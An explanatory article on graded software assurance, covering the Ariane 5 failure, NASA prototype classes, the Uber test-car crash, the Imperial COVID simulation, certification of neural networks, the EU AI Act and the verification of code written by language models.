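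Cost has also limited the method, since three versions cost roughly three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. The lower cost does not make the versions' failures any more independent.

### Ariane 5's first flight

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. It had two inertial reference units, which measured its movements and sent the rocket's orientation to the main computer. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The inquiry board, chaired by Lions, reported in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that both units had identical hardware and software, nearly all of it taken from the older Ariane 4.

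Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that controllers could restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the developers kept it to avoid changing software that worked.

The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The programmers had found seven variables that might be too large for such a conversion. They protected four, but left this one and two others unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed these three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

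This was true on Ariane 4, because the rocket could not gain enough horizontal velocity during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the main engine started, the number became too large and the backup unit's software raised an error. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, so the backup stopped. The active unit stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.

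The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It used the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, began to break apart and destroyed itself.

Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if the failure is random, since the other unit is probably healthy. Lions's board found that the Ariane programme had planned mainly for random failures. But the fault was systematic, so the same rule shut down both units even though their hardware was working.

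Separately written software in the backup might have saved the Ariane 5 flight. But the specification included the rule to shut down after an error and, by agreement among the project partners, omitted the rocket's trajectory. A second team could therefore have followed the same rule and made the same assumption about velocity.

Better separation within each unit would have been a more direct remedy. An error in alignment software that no longer had any purpose stopped the navigation software the rocket needed. The board recommended confining errors to the task where they occur, if technically feasible, and having sensors keep sending their best estimates. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that the alignment function would be off after lift-off and that a fault would no longer shut down the processor.

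A test could also have exposed the problem on the ground. The project had planned to use the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already qualified. Lions's board objected to treating the units' earlier use on Ariane 4 as proof that they would work on Ariane 5. The board wanted the documents for every critical device to include the limits on its use. Such a document for these units would have shown that Ariane 5's trajectory was outside their limits.

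## Rules for prototypes and exploratory code

The Ariane 5 team reused software that earlier engineers had built for flight, but engineers are sometimes tempted to reuse a prototype. A prototype is a program written to explore an idea, and nobody should rely on it in operation yet. Standards require very little work on a prototype, provided that it stays out of operation and can't hurt anyone.

### What Class E requires

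NASA's Class E covers software that explores a design concept or hypothesis, or that does minor analyses of scientific or experimental data. It runs on an ordinary computer or electronics laid out on a bench, and it doesn't support ground tests, flight tests or operations. A defect would typically waste the time of one user or a small group.

NASA excludes eight types of software from the class:

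- flight software
- software that directly supports an operational system, such as a spacecraft or a major research facility
- software that NASA intends to qualify for flight
- software that directly affects a mission's primary or secondary objectives
- software that could damage the integrity of engineering or scientific records
- software that engineers use in technical decisions about systems in operation or in development for operation
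- software that affects operational vehicles
- safety-critical software

The exclusion for technical decisions is hard to apply, because engineers explore a design to decide something. The script that compares engine layouts for the Moon lander can stay in Class E during early studies, but not once the project uses it to choose the real engine. Yet if an engineer drops a layout from an early study because of the script, that may settle the final design too, since nobody will look at that layout again.

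The exclusion for records is also hard to apply, because NASA gives file converters as an example of Class E software even though a converter that drops a column of figures corrupts the data. A team can limit the damage by keeping the original files.

NASA's *NPR7150 2D RMM Template for Class E* (2025), a form for project teams at the Langley Research Center, lists the 12 requirements that remain. The project manager must:

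1. compare buying the software with developing it
2. plan the work over the software's whole life, including security, and follow the plans
3. make sure NASA gets the source code in a form it can edit
4. comply with the requirements for the software's class
5. record any approved changes to those requirements in the project's plans
6. keep a matrix that shows how the project meets each requirement
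7. classify the software
8. keep the classification records for the life of the project
9. plan and carry out software assurance under NASA's safety standard
10. determine, together with safety staff, whether the software is safety-critical
11. consider whether other NASA projects could reuse the software
12. assess its cybersecurity

At Langley, a project can tailor seven of these with the usual approvals, but it needs a separate waiver to depart from the other five. Those five include classifying the software and checking whether it is safety-critical. A mistake in either could let dangerous software through without any required tests.

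NASA's *Class E Software* (2013), a Langley procedure based on an earlier version of the directive, required more. Teams had to write down what the software should do, test it and keep track of its versions. One person could still make up the whole team, write the requirements in a log, put a version number in the file name, and compare the results with laboratory measurements or a simpler model. A line manager approved the plan. The procedure is six pages long, while NASA's *Class D Software*, Langley's procedure for the next class up, is 21. Both were due to expire in 2018. The Class E practices take little effort, and they leave a team with requirements, test results and a version history to build on if its prototype succeeds.

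Aviation and the car industry have levels with even fewer rules, but they assign them by the consequences of failure and not by what the software is for:

| Level | What puts software there | What the developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Class E | It explores an idea or does minor analysis, and none of the eight exclusions applies | Meet 12 mostly administrative requirements |
| Aviation DAL E | Its failure would not affect safety | Nothing under DO-178C, once the regulator accepts the rating |
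| Automotive QM | Its hazards are too mild, too rare or too easy to control for an ASIL | Follow the company's ordinary quality management |

Software's DAL depends on the effect of its failure, regardless of how mature the software is. An airliner's film player can stay at DAL E for decades as a finished product, but an experimental autopilot can't be DAL E at any stage if its failure could crash the aircraft.

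### Throwaway and evolving prototypes

Light rules make sense while nobody knows what the requirements should be. Thoroughly verifying an early prototype would mostly confirm that it matched the team's guess at the requirements. The team learns more by showing the prototype to its future users and changing it the same afternoon.

In *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984), Barry Boehm, Terence Gray and Thomas Seewaldt had seven teams build the same small program. Four teams wrote a specification first, and three built a prototype and refined it. The finished programs performed about equally well, but the prototyping teams' programs had about 40% less code, took about 45% less effort, and were easier to learn and use. The specification teams produced more coherent designs and programs that handled errors better, the qualities safety-critical software needs most. Seven teams are too few to put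 much weight on the percentages.

Safety depends more on what happens to the prototype afterwards. A team uses a throwaway prototype to answer a question, then discards it and builds the real system separately. An evolving prototype gradually becomes the real system. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, recommended the first approach in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow". He withdrew the advice in the 1995 edition because he thought it wrongly assumed that a team builds a whole system in one pass. By then he preferred to grow a working program in small steps.

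In Boehm's spiral model of 1988, risk determines what a team does next. In each round of work, the team deals with the largest remaining uncertainty. If that is how people will use the system, the team builds a prototype. If the prototype is robust enough to build on, the team can develop it further. Otherwise, the team should use what it has learned to write a specification. Boehm warned that evolving a program can be hard to distinguish from writing code and fixing it until it seems to work.

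An evolving prototype needs the rules of its final level early on, because its early code will remain in the final system. NASA's definition of Class B reflects this by including systems in a test or demonstration if NASA has already scheduled their software to become part of a Class A or B system. A team therefore can't keep such a prototype in Class E until shortly before delivery. The danger with a throwaway prototype is that a manager sees it working and decides to keep it. Some teams guard against this by writing the prototype in a language that the final computer can't run.

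### Moving a prototype to a higher class

NASA requires a team to upgrade a Class E prototype once the concept has worked and a programme agrees to use the software in operation or test it in flight.

If NASA wants to fly a laboratory's prototype that estimates how much fuel is left in a crewed lander's tanks, the number of requirements rises from 12 to 100. The laboratory may have no recorded requirements or design, no peer reviews, no repeatable tests and no results from the real flight computer. If the program is safety-critical, its tests must also achieve 100% MC/DC. Some gaps cannot be filled afterwards. Class A software must come from an organisation with a CMMI level 3 rating, which a small laboratory is unlikely to have had.

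NASA's *Transition to a Higher Class* tells the team to compare the work it did with the work it would have done under the higher class from the beginning. The team must then assess the risk of each gap, repeat critical work such as testing in the environment where the software will operate, and reconsider any exceptions it received under the lower class. It doesn't have to recreate everything. NASA's *Transitioning to a Higher Class*, an older guide for the engineers who approve such changes, gives peer reviews as an example of work to do retroactively, but says cost estimates need to cover only the remaining work.

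Requirements written after the code are weaker evidence because their author can copy the program's mistakes. Suppose the fuel program warns when 5% of the fuel is left, but the engine becomes unreliable below 8%. An engineer who writes the requirement from the code will write "warn at 5%", and a tester will confirm that the program does so. If the engineer had started from the engine's data, the requirement would have said 8%, and the program would have failed the test.

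In aviation, deriving requirements or designs from existing code is called reverse engineering. Rierson, in *Reverse Engineering*, explains that companies use it when the records DO-178 calls for are missing or inadequate, or never existed. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*, an FAA-sponsored study, warns that misusing information in this process can conceal faults. It recommends that experts on the system check whether the program's behavior is safe for its intended use. In the fuel example, somebody who knows the engine would have to question the 5%.

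Regulators don't all trust reverse engineering. The study surveyed developers and the people who approve aviation software, and received 162 replies about software. Of the approvers, 18% said they rejected any project that used reverse engineering. Developers reported that regulators had initially rejected fewer than 5% of such projects, and nearly all eventually gained approval, often after changes to their plans. One open-source library that supports Ada programs gained approval for use up to Level A on the Boeing 787. But the study took its project data from Verocel, a company that does such reverse engineering, and included only approved projects, so it can't show how often the method fails.

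Reconstructing the records usually takes more work than keeping them from the start. The programmer may have left, or may have forgotten why a number is there, and each mistake found in a late review can force the team to change the code and repeat its tests. But if the old program is good, reconstruction can take less work than writing a new one. *Adapting DO-178C Processes by Implementing a Reverse Engineering Technique* (2014), from the Turkish research centre TUBITAK BILGEM, proposes reconstruction as a way to save effort on existing libraries. Mature libraries are better candidates than prototypes because many users have already run them and reported faults.

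NASA's guide also considers when to rewrite. If the gap is as large as the one between ordinary Class E and safety-critical Class A, upgrading may not be a realistic option at all. For smaller gaps, the guide offers a rough rule based on size:

| Existing program | Changes needed | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Rewrite if the program and changes are large together; otherwise weigh the risks |
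| Small | Large | Rewrite |
| Large | Small | Reuse |
| Large | Large | Weigh the risks |

This rule measures how much code the team would have to write, but not how much evidence is missing. A large prototype that needs few changes may be the hardest of the four to justify, because the team would have to review and test thousands of lines that it barely changed. The prototype is still useful if the software is rewritten. The new team starts with better requirements and can compare the two programs' results to look for mistakes, though it will miss any mistake that both share.

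### Prototypes that can hurt people

The word "prototype" tells us why somebody built a program but doesn't tell us what would happen if it failed. NASA's definition of Class B specifically includes large aircraft that their makers call "test", "experimental" or "demonstration" vehicles. One example is the piloted X-59, which NASA built to find out whether supersonic flight can be quiet enough for people on the ground. Its flight software has to meet the same 100 requirements as a Mars rover's.

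The same steering program for a small drone can fall into different classes depending on where it runs. A new program can be Class E in a desktop simulation. It is Class D if the drone flies inside a cage or on a tether, and Class C if it flies in public airspace or over a controlled range. A cage limits the harm as a mechanical stop on a valve does, and it lets engineers keep changing the program without having to meet 28 more requirements.

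Regulators also use restrictions on where and how people test as a substitute for assurance. In the United States, an experimental aircraft can fly without meeting the normal design standards, but its operator generally has to avoid densely populated areas and may not carry paying passengers. A company that tests an automated car in ordinary traffic can't keep the public away, so it depends much more on a person who can take over.

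### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB published its findings in November 2019.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away and travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the software reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

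With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard for no reason. It alerted the operator, who had been looking at her phone, and began to slow the car only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while the experimental system was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

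The NTSB named the distracted operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, Herzberg's impairment by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and about five months before the crash it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

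Uber's design relied on the operator to catch every software error but gave her almost no help. In the study that NHTSA cited, distracted drivers took 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, so an alert 0.2 seconds before impact came too late for anyone to use. The operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road continuously, on a route she had driven many times, in a car that seldom required her to intervene. Staying attentive gets harder as a prototype improves, because the operator has less to do.

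ISO 26262 applies to cars in series production, so it didn't require an ASIL for the experimental system. Later guidance deals with the tests themselves:

- **Test drivers.** SAE International, which writes standards for the car industry, revised its guidance on road tests of automated prototypes, J3018, in 2019 and 2020. It covers matters such as how companies should train test drivers and manage their workload.
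- **Safety cases.** The British Standards Institution published PAS 1881 in 2020. It sets out what a company's safety case for a trial should contain, including the route, the vehicle and the people who supervise it. The British government's code of practice for trials also asks for a safety case.

These documents are not law by themselves, though an authority can make them a condition of a permit. They concentrate on the trial because the driving software is too immature to be shown safe. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), by Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk, similarly argues that a company must show that the driver will respond in time, that the response will work, and that the software won't fail too suddenly for a person to handle. Uber's car would have failed the first condition. On this view, the controls for taking over need a high level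 of assurance even if the driving software doesn't, just as a monitor needs a higher level than the program it checks.

### The COVID-19 simulation

Research code can also become important without controlling anything. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a report on the new coronavirus. Their simulation predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop the epidemic, and about 250,000 under the milder measures then under discussion. The report helped persuade the British government to impose a lockdown a week later. Ferguson said the program was thousands of lines of undocumented C that he had written more than 13 years earlier to study influenza.

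Under NASA's rules, a program like this would have left Class E once officials began using it for such decisions. Imperial had no equivalent rule, and a proper upgrade would have taken months when there were only days to act.

In late April, Imperial released a version of the code that outside programmers had helped to tidy up. On 6 May, a software engineer using the pseudonym Sue Denim published a harsh review on the website Lockdown Sceptics. Her main complaint was that the program could give different results from the same inputs. The simulation uses random numbers, but starting it with the same "seed" should produce the same sequence of numbers and so the same result. Users at the University of Edinburgh had reported that when they saved part of the simulated population and loaded it again, the predicted number of deaths over 80 days changed by about 80,000. Denim also criticized the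 lack of automated tests and called for the retraction of all papers based on the code.

Imperial's defenders replied that the researchers ran the simulation many times and averaged the results. A fault that only changed the random numbers would have the same effect as another run and would hardly move the average. Averaging deals with that kind of fault but not with one that pushes every run in the same direction, and without tests nobody could be sure that the program had no such fault.

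Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then checked whether the released code reproduced the March report. He used CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent person reruns the software behind published research. Most of his figures were within 5% of the originals, and he confirmed that the main findings were reproducible. Critics could no longer reasonably claim that the results depended on when someone ran the program. But the check was not meant to establish whether the model was right, and because Eglen used Imperial's own code and input data, a mistake in either would have appeared in both sets of results.

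Denim concluded that code of this quality could not support any scientific claim, while Ferguson, working from much the same facts, maintained that the criticisms did not affect the science. The critics were right about the engineering, since a program that influences national policy ought to have tests and documentation. But they did not show that any fault had changed the report's conclusions, and the government's advisers also had results from separate models, including one from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

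Later studies found larger problems in the inputs. Edeling and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, examined the program's 940 input parameters and found that 19 had the most influence. The program could amplify uncertainty in these inputs by up to 300% in its predictions. The March report had assumed that each infected person would initially infect about 2.4 others. Ken Rice and colleagues at Edinburgh reran the model for the *BMJ* in October 2020 and found that it would have forecast the first wave well with a value of about 3.5. Better unit tests would not have revealed this error, because the code processed the value correctly.

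## Machine-learned components and AI-written code

Imperial's simulation depended on 940 input values chosen by researchers, and a wrong value could make its results wrong even if the code was correct. A neural network may depend on millions of values, known as weights, which are set by a training program rather than by people. Engineers give the program many examples, and it adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the examples well enough.

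In graded assurance, assuring a product that contains a learned component, such as a network that finds pedestrians in camera images, is a separate problem from assuring ordinary code written by a language model. Engineers can still read, trace and test a brake controller written by a language model, but they can't do the same with the pedestrian network.

### Why tracing and coverage fail for neural networks

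A network consists of many small units. One unit might calculate 0.8a − 0.5b + 0.1 from two inputs, a and b, then pass on the result if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The code for this is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and is much the same whether the network recognises aircraft or handwriting. Changing 0.8 to −0.8 could ruin the network, even though the code would stay the same.

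In conventional avionics, reviewers can trace source code to the requirements behind it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft aviation standard for machine learning, explains why they can't do this for a neural network. Training produces the detailed design, which people can't directly understand or trace to what the aircraft needs. For example, if a requirement is to detect every aircraft within two kilometres, no engineer can point to the weights that satisfy it.

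Structural coverage is just as uninformative, because a single camera image may run every statement in the network's code. Engineers could instead treat each unit as a decision with two outcomes, positive or not, but the network's answer depends on the combination of outcomes across all units. A small network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in its software handbook, says that traditional code coverage does not apply and asks teams to show that each component of a network affects its output. This resembles MC/DC, but it does not show that the output is correct.

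Randomness is a smaller problem than people often assume. The Air Current points out that a frozen network, which has stopped learning, can give the same output for the same input every time, and the first certification efforts concentrate on frozen networks. The page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the group drafting the standard, nevertheless attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. A harder problem than randomness is that two nearly identical images can produce different answers. In ordinary code, a tester can find the pressure limit and test on both sides of it, but a network has no such limit to look up.

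### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA's proposed alternative is learning assurance, which moves much of the checking from the code to the data and the training. For a network that looks for other aircraft, the work could go like this:

1. The team defines the operating conditions the network has to handle, such as daylight, cloud, rain and aircraft of every common size. EASA calls this the operational design domain.
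2. It writes measurable requirements, for example that the network detects 99.9% of aircraft at two kilometres.
3. It collects and labels images, and shows that they are accurate and represent all the defined conditions.
4. It trains the network, then tests it on images that it kept out of the training.
5. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer, often with less precise weights, and tests it again.
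6. It monitors the network in service, in case conditions drift away from those in the training data.

Testing can support a moderate claim about such a network. As with a reactor's shutdown system, about 30,000 tests without a failure would support a rate of one miss in 10,000. The images must be independent, though. Frames from one sunny afternoon are so similar that 30,000 of them are closer to a single test, and they would not show how well the network works in fog.

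EASA sorts AI systems into three levels by how they share work with people:

| AI level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person | Suggests airports for a diversion |
| 2 | Works with a person as a team | Flies an agreed diversion while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Acts with advanced automation | Flies a cargo aircraft while a person watches remotely, or nobody does |

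These levels resemble the military's control categories. The work EASA expects depends on both the AI level and the DAL, because a Level 1 system that gives bad advice about weather could still contribute to a crash.

EASA published guidance for levels 1 and 2 in a 2024 concept paper. It also commissioned a two-year research project from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis to find concrete ways for applicants to show that they had met the learning assurance objectives. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, which covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency still had to respond to them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular fields of aviation. In June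 2026, EASA extended its concept paper to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

The draft standard is behind schedule too. SAE and EUROCAE have worked on it since 2019, and a first SAE ballot in 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. They had aimed to publish it in June 2026. By late October, EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. It did not expect the supporting reports until mid-2027.

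The 2025 draft of the standard covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also covers components only up to DAL C, so a team can't use it if the safety analysis gives the learned component level A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE say this limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology, and they plan to cover more kinds of learning in a second issue.

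### A collision-avoidance network with a monitor

Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft uses a network to choose how to turn away from other traffic, and a wrong choice could destroy an airliner. On its own, the network would need DAL A, and the draft standard would not apply. The designers therefore add a conventional monitor and backup.

The cargo aircraft and an airliner are flying straight at each other, each at 100 metres a second, so the gap closes by 200 metres a second. The network normally starts a gentle turn when they are 5 kilometres apart. The backup can only make a hard turn, which takes 8 seconds to move the aircraft 300 metres aside, while the gap closes by 1,600 metres. The monitor checks once a second and needs up to a second to switch controllers, which can add another 400 metres. It therefore has to switch to the backup if the aircraft are within 2,000 metres of each other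 and on course to pass less than 300 metres apart.

The monitor and backup need DAL A. The network can drop to DAL C, the lowest level that ARP4754 allows alongside a DAL A component when the combined failure would be catastrophic. DAL C is also the highest level that the draft standard accepts for the network, so it is the only level that satisfies both.

The monitor works only if it receives the airliner's position. If that position comes from a second network that detects aircraft in camera images, and that network misses the airliner, the first network, the monitor and the backup all fail together. The monitor needs a separate source, such as the airliner's transponder signals, and probably radar for aircraft without a transponder. The European space agencies' handbook on machine learning (ECSS, 2024) describes a similar arrangement, a "safety cage" that separates warning states from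 catastrophic ones.

Engineers can sometimes prove properties of the network as well. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, examined 45 small networks, each with 300 units, for a drone version of an airborne collision-avoidance system. The networks replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes with less than 3 megabytes of weights. The researchers proved, for instance, that certain networks would always advise a turn in some dangerous situations, and they found networks that violated another desired property. They could do this because each network took only five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so "close and approaching from the left" was easy to write as a formula. Nobody has a formula for "this image contains an aircraft", so a similar proof can't establish that a camera network detects aircraft correctly.

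### Cars, industrial control and NASA

Carmakers already had ISO 21448 for systems that cause harm without breaking down, such as a camera dazzled by low sun, or Uber's software, which worked as designed but did not allow for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, brings ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 together for learned components. It covers safety requirements, training data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring after sale. ISO 26262 still sets the ASIL, so a carmaker can have an ASIL D requirement for a neural network but no table showing how much data that level calls for.

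ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI in two ways. It first asks whether existing safety standards are enough for the technology:

- **Class I:** Engineers can use existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the necessary assurance.
- **Class III:** No known set of methods is enough.

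The report then classifies AI by how engineers use it, with separate categories for networks that make decisions inside a safety system, those that help to develop the system, and those that have no influence on safety. The report contains no requirements, and ISO and IEC have been working on a three-part specification, TS 22440, to supply them.

NASA recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical roles unless the responsible authority has approved a safety case. The safety case must describe the hazards, the safeguards, the operating conditions and the remaining risk. NASA also wants automatic cut-offs that act when the system violates a safety limit, and validation on data outside the training and test sets. It admits that there is not yet a provable way to certify machine learning for safety-critical roles.

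Its handbook also says that learned components must meet all the applicable requirements in the software directive. One of these is 100% MC/DC for safety-critical software, but the same handbook topic describes MC/DC as inapplicable to neural networks. A project could presumably resolve the conflict through tailoring, by asking its technical authorities to accept other evidence.

### The EU AI Act

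The European Union's AI Act grades AI systems by their use. EU lawmakers delayed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026 through a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus, which the EU Council finally approved in June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. These are the tiers and their current dates:

| Tier | Examples | When the rules apply |
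|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | Since 2 February 2025 |
| High risk because of the use | Hiring, safety components in power and water supply | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High risk because of the product | Many medical devices, lifts | From 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, generated images | Since 2 August 2026, with some extra time for existing systems |
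| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No specific requirements |

More rules, mainly on generated content, took effect on 2 December 2026, as THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) notes for research projects. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions, so a prototype loses much of this exemption once it is tested outside the laboratory.

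The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and provide for human oversight. It has only one high-risk tier, however, so manufacturers still need the industry's own levels to decide how much more work should go into preventing a fatal failure than a minor injury.

The Act leaves EU lawmakers and agencies to build its high-risk requirements into the separate rules for aircraft, cars and trains, rather than applying them directly. EASA drafted its proposal partly for this reason. The Digital Omnibus extended this approach to factory and warehouse machinery, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add the AI safeguards to the EU's machinery rules.

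In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the change. They describe a forklift whose emergency brake never engages because its AI fails to recognise a worker, and which keeps no record that could explain the failure. Manufacturers can follow AI standards voluntarily in the meantime, but the officials argue that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. New EU machinery rules will narrow the gap from January 2027 by requiring an outside assessment for some safety components that learn. Perhaps more importantly, Ståhl and Romani also warn that AI-supported braking could fall outside the high-risk tier altogether if lawmakers narrow the definition of "safety component".

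### What Waymo's record can show

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has far more operating experience with learned components in traffic than any test programme could provide. According to a company analysis reported by Fortune in November 2026, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June.

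Luck can't easily explain a difference this large. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 180, chance would normally move Waymo's number by only about 26 either way. The result depends more on whether Waymo chose a fair comparison, with similar streets and similar reporting of minor injuries.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. American drivers of all kinds are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be normal over Waymo's distance. Even a record with no deaths would rule out only rates above 1.1 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, and that is close to the human average. At an average of 30 kilometres an hour, the cars drove for about 14.5 million hours, or half a percent of the failure-free time needed to support aviation's standard of one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

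Waymo also changed its software during those miles and drove mostly in places it had chosen. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and says nobody crashed or was hurt. The incident would not have raised its injury rate, but it revealed a weakness that cars with the same software could share. By the end of the month the company had issued two safety recalls, according to Carscoops, and did not yet have a fix for one.

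Waymo's figures are therefore good evidence that its cars injured fewer people on the roads they drove and with the software they ran. They can't replace an analysis of what a new software version might do on a different road. The figures became available only after the cars had driven among the public, so regulators needed another basis for allowing the first million miles.

### NASA's rule on generated code

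The usual levels apply to an ordinary program written by a language model. The AI Act and the standards for learned components don't cover a program merely because a language model wrote it. NASA's directive explicitly requires projects to verify and validate automatically generated source code with the same standards and processes as hand-written code.

NASA introduced a rule on generated code in revision B of the directive, years before language models could write useful programs. Revision B already required verification, and the current version adds the comparison with hand-written code. The project manager must also validate the generator, limit where the team may use its output, track its versions and inputs, and decide how people may edit the generated code. The rule applies to classes A, B, C and F.

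It was a response to a different kind of tool, a generator that translates an engineer's model of a control system into code. The model might be a diagram with boxes for sensors and motors. NASA had seen this go wrong on the International Space Station project, where a generator called MatrixX could cause serious problems if teams didn't test each unit and control versions. Editing the generated code by hand made the problems worse. NASA requires teams to verify the output of even well-tested generators, such as those in Simulink and MATLAB.

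Some of the older advice doesn't suit language models. An earlier edition of the NASA handbook treats fully generated code as disposable, since a team that keeps the diagram and the generator can always regenerate the same code. A language model may produce different code from the same prompt, and the company that runs the model may withdraw it. So a team using one has to keep the code itself, along with the prompt and the exact version of the model.

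NASA's handbook topic on AI covers language models and lists the code-generation rule among the requirements it extends, but gives no separate procedure for code that language models write. The general rule therefore applies, so if a model writes 500 lines of code for Orion's guidance, those lines need the same reviews and tests as 500 lines from an engineer.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

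A team can skip checking a tool's output if it has evidence that the tool is trustworthy enough. Assembling this evidence is called tool qualification. In aviation, the effort depends on the software's level and on what could happen if the tool made a mistake. DO-178C has five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| What the tool does | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
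|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and lets the team skip other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software, and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A faulty code generator can introduce errors into the aircraft's software, whereas a faulty checking tool can only miss errors that are already there. At TQL-1, a tool's developers have to work about as carefully as the developers of Level A software.

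A language model has little chance of qualifying as a code generator at that level. The developers would have to specify the correct output for every permitted input, but the input is ordinary language. CRA's *Beyond Code* (2026), a report on a workshop of AI and software engineering experts, calls the result a "lossy translation gap", because ordinary language is ambiguous and has no formal meaning. The developers would also have to trace the tool's design to its requirements, which doesn't work for the weights of a language model or any other neural network. Each new version of the model would need new evidence.

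No standard qualifies human programmers either. Aviation assumes that they make mistakes and has other people check their work. The simplest approach is to treat a language model the same way. US Department of Defense guidance similarly calls for traceable code, clear limits on use and ways to validate the results.

The same model could be more useful as an extra reviewer. If it reads the code after the team has done all the required checks, any fault it misses leaves the team no worse off, and the model needs no qualification. NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* recommends AI tools for checking requirements and finding defects. However, human reviewers may start to read less carefully because the model also reviews the code.

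### When one model writes the code and the tests

Suppose the requirement for the cabin valve is to close "after three low pressure readings". The safety engineers meant three in a row, so that a brief sensor fault would not close the valve. A language model instead writes a program that counts every low reading since take-off and closes the valve after three in total. The same model then writes tests that supply three low readings with normal ones in between, and that pass if the valve closes. The program passes these tests, which can reach 100% MC/DC, even though the valve may close when it shouldn't.

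It matters how independent the tests are from the code. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misreads one requirement in 100. If a separate tester repeats the mistake one time in ten, one of every 1,000 requirements is misread and gets through testing. If the same model writes the tests and repeats the mistake eight times in ten, eight get through. Using a second model may help less than expected, because models trained on similar text could misread the same sentence, much as Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes while working separately.

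Some evidence suggests that passing tests is a weak sign of quality. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automated tests. LeadDev reports that the maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of them, depending on the model. Some of these rejections have little to do with safety, since the maintainers also judged style and project conventions. The Decoder adds that the study used models weaker than the leading ones of early 2026, which others have since overtaken. The exact share is therefore out of date, though even a better model can't learn about a requirement from benchmark tests that omit it.

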